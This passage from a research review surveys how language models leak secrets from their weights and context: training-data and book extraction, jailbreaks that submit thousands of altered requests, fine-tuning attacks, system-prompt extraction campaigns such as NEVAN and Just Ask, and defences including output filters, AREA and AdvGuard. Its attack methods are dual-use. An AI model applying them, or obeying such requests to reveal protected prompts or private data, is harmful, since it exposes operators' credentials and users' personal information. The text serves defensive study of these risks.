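If these facts had been secrets, a user who asked directly would have got them every time from context but almost never from weights. The result for weights probably understates what they held, because other prompts might have worked better. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its pay policy would also keep adjusting the training until the model could answer them.

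How much ends up in the weights depends heavily on what was in the context during training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries. They planted 64 records, each with a customer name and a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. One version of the training data also had the code in the input, while the other had the word "redacted" in its place.

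They then hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each. If the true code has rank r, its exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r, which is 13.29 for the top rank and about 1 for a rank near the middle. Median exposure reached 13.29 by 16 appearances when the code was redacted in training, but was still below 1.2 after 64 when the code was visible. Yet the models trained on visible codes copied the code perfectly whenever it was in the input, and copied a different code when the researchers substituted one.

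The training rule probably explains the difference. Once a model has learned to copy, it gives the visible code a probability close to 1, so the error −log p is near zero and training does little to store the code in the weights. A company that trains an assistant on conversations in which it quotes from supplied documents may therefore leave less of those documents in the weights than one that trains on the questions and answers alone. This protection would not extend to training on the documents themselves. These experiments computed the error only on the answers, and so never trained the model to predict the input text.

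These measurements also depend on factors unrelated to the secret. In a model that reads screenshots, adding other planted codes to the training data raised the median exposure of codes that appeared only once from 4.11 to 6.99. An owner who plants a few codes and finds no leak could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the real secrets are safe.

### Training can weaken the protection of context

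The weights also determine what a model does with a secret in its context. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on data that seemed harmless and then tested whether they still kept private information private. The models were Llama 3 8B and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

The main training set had 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two possible answers. For example, when the request is about a user's last appointment, the "control" answer gives the date and offers further help. The "helpful" answer adds that the assistant noticed a discussion of back pain and found some articles. One copy of each model trained on the helpful answers and another on the control answers.

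One test, PrivacyLens, has 493 scenarios in which an assistant has seen sensitive information and must decide whether to pass it on. In one scenario, a bank manager asks for insights on saving to send to his son, and his notes contain a customer's balance. After training on the helpful answers, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.1% to 5.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 84.2% to 1.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest relative drop, from 64.5% to 39.6%. On CIMemories, which checks whether messages written by the model include inappropriate details from a user's stored memories, the average relative drop was only about 15%.

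There are reasons to think that the largest figures overstate the problem.

- The PrivacyLens question had two options, so a coin toss would score about 50%. A score of 1.6% means that the model approved nearly every disclosure, and it may have picked up a habit of saying yes as well as losing its judgement about privacy.
- The helpful data was not entirely innocent. The prompt that generated it asked for answers that cross boundaries without looking malicious.
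- Goel and colleagues say that control training cost less than 1.5%, but their own absolute scores show GPT-4o falling from 95.3% to 79.3% and GPT-4.1 mini from 95.5% to 82.0%. Some of the damage in those models seems to come from fine-tuning as such.

The results with ordinary public datasets better indicate what a typical company might experience. Compared with the original models, PrivacyLens scores fell by 20% to 24% after training on empathetic conversations, by 17% to 19% after training on customer support chats, and by 19% to 20% after training on code full of debugging messages. Training on school mathematics problems had almost no effect. Scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2% after training on the empathetic and support data, so a company that ran only standard safety tests would have missed the drop in PrivacyLens scores.

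Goel and colleagues also put 32 to 256 demonstrations of eager assistance in the context instead of training on them, and found no statistically significant drop on either test. This suggests that the lasting change came from the weights, although the result does not rule out a small effect from the demonstrations. But *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that Llama 2 chat models became more likely to reveal personal information from earlier in a conversation after seeing examples of successful leaks. Fine-tuning had mixed effects in that study, so it does not always cause the collapse.

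Moving a secret from training data to retrieval therefore does not end the risk from training, because fine-tuning on unrelated files can change how the model handles the secret. Checking the user's permissions would not have helped in the bank example either, because the manager was entitled to see the balance and the son was not.

### Context can change what the weights leak

Text in the context can also affect how much a model discloses from its weights. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from three models whose training data included the Enron emails. They added retrieval from Wikipedia passages that contained none of these details. In ten-turn conversations where the model could see its earlier turns, retrieval reduced the number of details disclosed by 26% to 38%. When the application cleared the history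 after each turn, the reduction was 74% to 83%.

The relevance of the passages explained little of the reduction in disclosures. With history cleared, random passages of the same length produced at least 91% of the reduction. With retrieval on, keeping the history multiplied disclosures by 3.6 to 4.9. Khaderi and colleagues contrast this with earlier single-question tests, in which retrieval cut extracted email addresses from 245 to 2. Auditing with one question at a time could therefore make the weights look much safer than they are. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) likewise found that added context suppressed some memorized passages but made others extractable.

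Khaderi and colleagues counted a detail as a match only if it was absent from everything the model had received for that turn. Without this rule, between 29% and 53% of the matches in their main experiment would have been copies from the input. Anyone comparing leaks from weights and context needs a similar check to avoid attributing context leaks to the weights.

### Which store leaked more

When people could query both the weights and the context, the context usually leaked more. But the experiments left out permission checks and gave the model the secret regardless of who was asking. The usual advice to prefer retrieval to training therefore depends on those checks, not on context being a safer place for a secret.

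| What counts as a leak | What the attacker has | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring that a real example was present | The example and the model's label probabilities | Context leaked more, except on one task at 10% false alarms | Duan and colleagues |
| Detecting a planted secret | The secret and the ability to send queries | Context leaked completely despite instructions and a filter; no test of weights | Choi and colleagues |
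| A correct answer to a direct question | The ability to send queries | Context leaked more: 100%, against 0–5% from weights | Niu and colleagues |
| Recalling a planted code | The surrounding record, and probabilities for ranking codes | Context leaked more if training showed the code in the input; weights also leaked strongly if training hid it | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Passing a secret to the wrong person | Nothing; the assistant discloses it in normal use | Only context held secrets; fine-tuning made disclosure more likely | Goel and colleagues |
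| Recovering contact details from training | A ten-turn chat | Only weights held the details; adding retrieved text reduced leakage | Khaderi and colleagues |

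## Recovering training text from deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had fine-tuned or could inspect. The companies behind commercial models do not publish the training data. They train the models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. Researchers have still recovered training text from these models, including nearly all of a Harry Potter novel.

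### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting training data from large language models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked out the samples that seemed most likely to be memorized, and checked them against the training data. Hundreds were word-for-word copies, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

*Quantifying memorization across neural language models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish the usual single-try test. In this test, known as discoverable extraction, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, so an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Models reproduced more text when they were larger, when the training data contained more copies of the passage, and when the prompt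 included more of the preceding text. The standard test therefore probably overstates what an attacker who knows only a few words of a passage could extract, and understates what one who knows several pages could.

A test that counts only word-for-word matches misses near-verbatim copies. Cooper and colleagues found that 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word from the open model OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

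The standard test also works poorly on chatbots, because they tend to respond to a passage instead of continuing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around this in *Scalable extraction of training data from (production) language models* (2023) by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model sometimes began to output training text instead. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters. Because the researchers could not see OpenAI's training data, they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of public web text. The attacker did not need to know any of the text in advance, but could not choose what came out.

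### Nearly whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen specific books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because an open Llama model was already known to have memorized them heavily, so the sample favours successful extraction.

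The attack had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. It automatically submitted randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 times, until one worked. In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text, until it refused, reached the end or used up the budget.

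Their score, near-verbatim recall, is deliberately strict. The software first finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Recall is the number of matching words left divided by the number of words in the book. An isolated 60-word quotation would not count, even if it were perfect, and neither would a passage that appeared out of order.

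For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one run per model gave these results:

| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Requests to continue | Cost of the second phase | Longest near-verbatim block | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words | 70.3% |
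| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words | 4.0% |

The table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model, and changing them made a large difference to the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700. A leak of either length from a ten-thousand-word policy document would be serious.

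As a check, the researchers ran the first phase on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. It failed on every model, as it should, and did the same for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, possibly for unrelated reasons. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

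According to the news report *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was impractical for normal users and took more effort than buying the book. That is a reasonable answer for novels but not for secrets. A competitor's pay policy, for example, cannot be bought, and $120 would be a very low price for it.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

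An attacker who can fine-tune a model may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI and Google let paying customers fine-tune their models through an API, and a company might let its own departments fine-tune a shared model further. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make ChatGPT reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They split books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each excerpt, about half its length. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn summaries back into the original text, and tested them on 81 books, by 47 authors, that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models made 100 attempts at every excerpt.

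Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote passages that paraphrased the plot, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the longest run from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by 32 other writers. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on synthetic stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the text was already in the weights and that fine-tuning on real books made it retrievable.

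The paper reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. This figure is book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any of the attempts. Before calculating it, the software removes five-word sequences that also appear in the summary. Average coverage was 35% when the models had trained on the same author and 49% when they had trained on Murakami.

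*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, September 2026) calls this measurement invalid. Cooper, who co-authored both the book-extraction study and Nasr and colleagues' work, wrote the critique after people planning copyright lawsuits asked about citing the paper. Cooper makes four main objections.

- Five words are too few. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can turn up by chance, and a model makes 100 attempts at every excerpt, so it writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. In 24 of the 243 pairings of a book with a model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single attempt reproduced more than 20 words in a row from its excerpt.
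- The summaries may give the text away. They contain names, events and distinctive words in the original order, and a capable model could rebuild short phrases from them without having memorized anything. Removing shared five-word sequences does not prevent this.
- Liu and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would show how high coverage goes without any memorization.
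- The paper does not report costs. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and the result is a scatter of fragments that a reader would need the book to put in order.

Cooper accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine and that fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text. The dispute is about how much of each book the models had memorized and whether the output could replace the book for a buyer.

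The November 2026 version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has data relevant to the first two objections, though it does not cite Cooper. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the coverage in the tests on other authors. If that share is typical, only about 11% of the average book appeared in runs of ten words or more. Liu and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models' output with unrelated books and found average coverage of 11%, below the 35% and 49% for the right books. They take this as proof that the higher scores reflect memorization. But the comparison does not address the objection about summaries, because the models had received summaries of a different book from the one their output was compared with. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored only 7% on the right books, less than the fine-tuned models scored on unrelated ones, so fine-tuning may raise coverage partly by making the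 models write more like novelists.

A further check found almost no correlation between how much of an excerpt appeared in its summary and how much the model reproduced. The check used the longest match for each excerpt, so it is reassuring about long passages but provides little evidence about the short runs that make up most of the coverage.

Cooper seems right that the 85–90% figure is not the share of a book that the models had memorized. The objection about cost is weaker for secrets. Spread over 81 books, $11,500 is about $140 per book, close to what Ahmed and colleagues spent extracting the Harry Potter novel. The long runs, which neither side disputes, matter more to the owner of a secret than the percentage does, because one genuine 460-word run from a pay policy could disclose several people's salaries.

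### Refusing to output a text is not the same as lacking it

Owners can't safely test a model by asking it for the secret and seeing whether it refuses, as GPT-4.1's 4.0% result shows. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the books when they started again from the first sentence of each later chapter and retried after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later answered the identical one.

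The difference is easier to see in an open model, which researchers can test before and after it is trained as an assistant. Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B reached 92% coverage before that training and copied up to 2,680 words in a row. Afterwards coverage was 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it again to 49.7% to 80.3%. The exact percentages are open to Cooper's objections, but a run of 2,680 words cannot be chance. Training the model as an assistant appears to have made the text much harder to elicit without removing it from the weights.

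An output filter can withhold text from the user while confirming that the model can produce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it had been about to recite. This design would be unsuitable for a confidential document, because an attacker would learn from the notice that the document was in the training data and that the prompt was working.

The protection a refusal gives therefore depends on the attacker. A refusal may stop Bob, the employee who asks an ordinary question about pay. It is less likely to stop someone who can automate thousands of requests, and it offers little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model or who has the weights.

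A failed extraction with no refusal is also ambiguous. *The Duchess War* may have been missing from the training data, present but not memorized, or memorized but not recoverable with the prompts that Ahmed and colleagues tried. Only the companies can check whether it was in the training data.

### From famous books to secrets

These results may not apply to secrets, mainly because a company's confidential document may occur only once in the training data, whereas copies, excerpts and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the web. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its coverage.

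In *Deduplicating training data mitigates privacy risks in language models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one. Suppose ten copies of the access key give an attacker the same 0.001 chance per try as in the earlier calculation, or even odds after about 700 tries. If the same ratio held, a single copy would give about a one-in-a-million chance per try, and the attacker would need around 700,000 tries for even odds. That many tries would be expensive but possible, and a service could reasonably be expected to notice them. The ratio is an average from models that are small by current standards, and individual sequences can differ greatly from it.

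Secrets may also occur in training data more often than their owners think. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted several items from GPT-2 that appeared in just one training document. One was an 87-character random string, which its document contained ten times. An access key can easily be repeated too, if engineers paste it into a dozen configuration files.

The size of the rest of the training data also matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Hubble on text with sensitive items inserted. When a password appeared once, models trained on less text memorized it better. This raises the risk for a company that fine-tunes on a few thousand internal files, because each file makes up a much larger share of the data than a web page does in a commercial model's training. Fine-tuning also often goes through the same files several times, and repetition exposed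 the hidden codes in the OpenAI experiment.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) provides some evidence on personal data seen a few times. The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 Enron emails for five passes, chosen to make sure there was memorization to measure, and then tried to recover email addresses and phone numbers. Given the preceding text, Llama 2 7B reproduced 35.9% of the email addresses. It may have guessed some of these, since many Enron addresses can be worked out from a person's name. Nobody can guess an access key that way, so the result probably overstates the risk to keys after the same amount of training.

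The study's main subject was diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in any order, using the text on both sides. An attacker with a redacted copy of a document can therefore have the model fill in the redacted parts. This recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as giving only the preceding text. One model, LLaDA-8B, recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. With Llama 2, a conventional model, an attacker can generate candidates and pick the one that best fits the text that follows, and this method did better than the diffusion models. Companies and courts often publish documents with names or figures blacked out. If someone has fine-tuned a model on the originals, an attacker could use the published version as a prompt to recover the missing parts.

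Books and secrets also differ in how easily an attacker can get the text needed for a prompt. An attacker can look up the first line of a novel but would have to guess the first line of a pay policy. "This policy applies to all employees" would be a fair guess, but it might be too common to lead the model to one company's document. An access key often follows a predictable label in a configuration file, but so do thousands of other keys. The fine-tuning attack required much more knowledge of the text, because the researchers wrote the summaries from the books. Even so, 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words that GPT-4o produced came from a different excerpt than the one in the prompt. Someone who has seen part of a confidential document might therefore be able to extract other parts.

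The attacker must then recognise whether the extraction has succeeded. Ahmed and colleagues had to compare the output with the book, because GPT-4.1 wrote pages with the right characters and events from *A Game of Thrones*, none of which counted as extraction. Invented pay rules could look just as convincing to an attacker who doesn't have the original. This gives the policy document some protection, but not the access key, which is easy to check.

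The usual scores are also a poor measure of whether a model leaks short secrets. A 16-character random key is far shorter than the 50 tokens used in the standard test, yet a model could not produce a correct one by coincidence. A model could output a hundred real keys and still have a near-verbatim recall of zero. A developer who reports a low extraction rate may therefore be right that the model rarely reproduces books, but the rate is very little evidence that it won't leak credentials.

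Users have recovered at least one company's own document from a deployed model. In late 2025, a user extracted a largely faithful version of unpublished guidelines on which Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.5. There is much less evidence about ordinary business secrets in commercial models. Nasr and colleagues found personal details in about 17% of the ChatGPT outputs they checked, but those details came from public web pages. Nobody has published a comparable test for documents that were never public and appeared only once in a model's training data. A single copy of a secret in a huge body of training text is probably usually hard to extract from a commercial chatbot. The risk is considerably higher for a secret in a small fine-tuning set, where it is repeated or the model is trained on it several times.

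## Recovering hidden prompts from deployed models

Extracting a book from a model's weights sometimes took thousands of requests. A secret in the system prompt should be easier to extract, because its full text is in the model's context on every call. Many operators rely on an instruction in the same prompt not to reveal the secret.

### Why an instruction to keep a secret can fail

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one stream of text, so only training can teach it which to obey when they conflict. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks retrieved documents and tool outputs. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that models without this training often give the system prompt and the user's message the same priority. Training on examples of conflicting instructions helps, but a request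 unlike those examples may still succeed.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the mechanism inside three small open models. For each token it writes, a transformer gives every earlier token a score ℓ and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^ℓᵢ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + ... + e^ℓₙ)

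A token with more attention weight has more influence on what the model writes next. The researchers combined 10 system prompts with 100 protective instructions and 200 attacks. When an attack succeeded, the protective instruction tended to receive less attention relative to the attacker's message, starting with the first token of the response. The attention scores differed only slightly, but weights grow exponentially with scores, so a score one point higher gives about 2.7 times the weight.

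Yang and colleagues call this attention drift and consider it the root cause of leaks, but the evidence is mostly correlational. A model might instead attend less to the protective instruction because it is already about to comply with the attacker.

### A random code in 363 models

In November 2026, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues reported NEVAN, a test of 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and instructions never to reveal the code in any form, including translations and riddles, or confirm a guess. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A human researcher steered it part of the time. Software removed the code from each response before the agent saw it, so the agent could not carry the code from one model to another. An attempt counted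 as a capture only if a response contained the exact code.

The agent captured the code from 296 (86%) of the 346 models it could test and failed with the other 50. It could not test the remaining 17, for example because they were no longer available or did not return text.

Most captures took little effort. Prepared approaches, nearly all of them a single message, worked on 234 models. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and captured 59 more. Most of the successful requests asked the model to make a routine edit to its own instructions, such as rewording them. More than half involved a language other than English, usually French, but the researchers tried French first, so this doesn't show that French works best.

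Recent models from the leading companies ended up on both sides:

| Developer | Gave up the code | Did not give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
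| Alibaba | Qwen3.7 Max | Qwen3.8 Max Prime |

Newer models clearly did better, though with exceptions. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. Hermes 3 405B, based on a Llama model from 2024, also kept it secret. Some of these results may be luck, because the researchers did not systematically repeat their attempts. The 50 models that kept the code secret are also not independent cases, since about half are from OpenAI and many of those are variants of one another.

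A captured prompt shows that extraction succeeded in one conversation, but not how often the model would leak the prompt. If the prompt contains an access key, a single leak is enough to compromise the key.

Failing to capture the code is weaker evidence than capturing it. In the part of the campaign that the researcher steered, about 2,700 conversations produced only one more capture, which is evidence that the remaining models are harder to attack. But each model had only around 50 conversations. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of success, all 50 would fail 61% of the time. With a 5% chance, all 50 would still fail 8% of the time. By comparison, Ahmed and colleagues needed 5,179 altered requests before GPT-4.1 began to recite a novel.

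Requiring the exact code also hides partial leaks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro counts as one of the 50, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues noticed a pattern in its responses that could help an attacker test guesses. Confirming small pieces of a key can be enough to reveal all of it, as in the question-counting example.

### Prompts whose true text is unknown

Most operators want to hide ordinary text, not a random code. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had an AI agent try to recover the real hidden prompts of 41 commercial models in January 2026. The agent chose among 28 strategies that the researchers had written, half of them single requests and half longer conversations. Some disguised the form of the request and others relied on persuasion. At each step the agent used the strategy with the highest value of

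r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has used it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies that the agent has rarely tried. After 12 attempts, a strategy that had worked in six of ten tries would score 1.30, and one that had failed in both of its two tries would score 1.58, so the agent would give the second another chance.

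The researchers could not compare most of the results with the true prompts, so they converted the outputs into vectors and measured how similar they were to each other, both when the agent repeated a strategy and when it switched to a different one. They counted an extraction as successful if the average similarity was at least 0.7. By this measure, extraction succeeded on all 41 models, and 33 of them needed only a direct request.

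That 100% is much weaker evidence than NEVAN's 296 captures. Only Grok returned what looked like actual prompt text. For 68% of the models, the output was a basic statement of identity with general commitments to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Zheng and colleagues think these models learned the error in training, from text that other companies' models had written. If so, a consistent self-description can come from the weights. Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt, since a model reached through an API often runs without one.

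The method recovers real prompts in some cases. The prompt it recovered for Grok had a similarity of 0.89 with the one that Grok's developer, xAI, had published. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the similarity was 0.94 with text that others had recovered from the software package. For Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two other programming assistants with public source code, the similarities were 0.87 and 0.67.

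The method's elaborate way of choosing strategies may not matter much. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, a plain request scored 0.80, and the full method scored 0.89 after ten attempts.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two protective instructions by adding them to known prompts given to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Without protection, the average similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt was 0.719. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by 6.0%, to 0.676. A long instruction that described known kinds of attack and how to respond to them lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587. With Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the similarity, from 0.600 to 0.616.

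Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information under the stronger instruction, because every model scored above 0.5. That is hard to judge from the scores alone, because text on the same subject as the prompt can score well above zero without revealing anything. A similarity of 0.587 does not mean that 58.7% of the prompt leaked. Yang and colleagues found, for example, that Llama 2 still scored 0.41 under their own defence, partly because it explained its refusals at length. The percentages are therefore better for comparing the two instructions than for deciding whether either is good enough.

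NEVAN used a known secret and a strict test, so its captures are certain. They apply most directly to an access key, since the test would miss a policy document revealed by paraphrase. *Just Ask* counts paraphrases, which is right for a policy document, but without the true text it can count invented text as a leak. The best test for a policy document would use a known document as the secret and have a scorer check which of its facts the model revealed. The controlled part of *Just Ask* comes close, but it scores overall similarity rather than individual facts.

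### Leaks from applications in use

Neither study shows how often the applications people use leak their hidden prompts. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files and publish in OpenAI's store. They drew a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000, found 14,904 that still worked, and used an automated tool to send each a fixed set of test prompts. They report that 92.2% were vulnerable to leaking their system prompt. OpenAI's own models also had weaknesses but were generally more secure than the custom versions built on them.

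A custom GPT can expose the files its creator uploaded as well as its instructions. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that users can download these files if the creator has switched on the feature that runs code. A company that uploaded its pay policy might therefore leak the original document even if the model never recites any of it.

Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and sent every attack ten times. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm that the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten responses had consistent content and two researchers who reviewed the logs separately agreed. This is stricter than the scoring in *Just Ask*, though it still relies partly on consistency. Overall, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts,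 with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. This shows that such instructions often fail, but not how much they help, because Yang and colleagues do not give the same figure for the applications that did not leak. If nearly all of those had such an instruction, the instructions might be quite useful.

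The leaks usually exposed the application's own logic, which a competitor could copy. But 4.7% of the leaking applications also revealed content from private documents, 2.9% revealed developers' personal details, and 1.6%, or about 17 of the 1,200 applications sampled, revealed credentials or similar access details. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service. OWASP had been warning developers against putting credentials in prompts since its 2025 list.

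### What the defences cost

An output check examines the response before the user sees it. The simplest kind removes any text that overlaps with the system prompt. Every capture in NEVAN contained the exact code, so a few lines of ordinary software could have blocked all of them. The attacker would then probably have asked for the code in a disguised form, which a simple comparison would miss. PromptKeeper, a more elaborate check, tests statistically whether the response's probability fits a leak better than an ordinary answer. If it does, the model answers again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one.

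Developers can also replace the readable prompt with a set of vectors trained to make the model behave as it would with the original text. The model then cannot recite the prompt's wording, because that wording is not in its context. PromptObfuscation and SysVec both take this approach. SysVec inserts its vectors into the model's inner layers, so only those who control how the model runs can use it.

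Yang and colleagues also built a defence, AREA, which keeps the readable prompt and places a few vectors after the protective instruction. They train these vectors to increase attention to the instruction, make the model respond to sample attacks with a fixed refusal, and keep its answers to normal questions close to what they were before. Because the training targets refusal directly, AREA's success does not prove that attention drift caused the leaks.

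*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdvGuard, a system that monitors the user's questions. AdvGuard first checks each question by itself. It also links each question to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a classifier examines any group of linked questions that grows unusually large. If a group looks like an attempt to extract the prompt, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

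The table combines results from both studies. Yang and colleagues had a language model score, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt was revealed and how good the answers to normal questions were. Nayan and colleagues measured how often two automated attacks recovered the whole prompt word for word. The ranges cover the different models and attacks.

| Defence | Prompt content revealed, 1–10 (Yang and colleagues) | Quality of normal answers, 1–10 (Yang and colleagues) | Whole prompt recovered (Nayan and colleagues) |
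|---|---|---|---|
| None | not in the comparison | not in the comparison | 74–98% |
| Protective instructions | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 | 37–95% |
| Simple overlap filter | not tested | not tested | 9–33% |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 | 0–3% |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 | 1–14% |
| SysVec | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 | not tested |
| AREA | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 | not tested |
| AdvGuard | not tested | not tested | 1–9% |

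Substitute prompts resisted extraction best in Yang and colleagues' tests, but they made normal answers much worse. These prompts are vectors trained on a limited set of examples, which don't cover all the rules in a long prompt. In a trial with working agents, PromptObfuscation preserved a chatbot's persona but badly impaired an agent that had to follow many rules. It would therefore be a poor way to protect a pay policy with many exceptions. Training also took 12 to 39 minutes per prompt on a high-end chip, compared with about nine for AREA, and a developer would probably have to repeat it whenever the prompt changed.

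A substitute prompt also hides only the policy's wording, so a patient user can still learn its contents from the assistant's answers. Trained vectors can leak too, as the earlier comparison of prefix tuning with LoRA showed.

Nayan and colleagues found that PromptKeeper almost eliminated word-for-word leaks, but Yang and colleagues found that it still let a lot of information through on Llama 3.1 8B. Both results could be right, because the studies used different attacks and models, and Yang and colleagues also counted paraphrases. Nayan and colleagues did not report how much PromptKeeper harmed normal answers. Yang and colleagues found that it harmed them a lot, because answers to open-ended questions vary so much in probability that the check often wrongly flags them as leaks.

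AREA seems the best compromise in the table, but it also weakens under repeated attack. Yang and colleagues let an attacker refine its requests over 90 rounds and kept the requests whose results were closest to the true prompt. Similarity rose to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrase. This is a worst case, because a real attacker could not select requests this way without already knowing the prompt.

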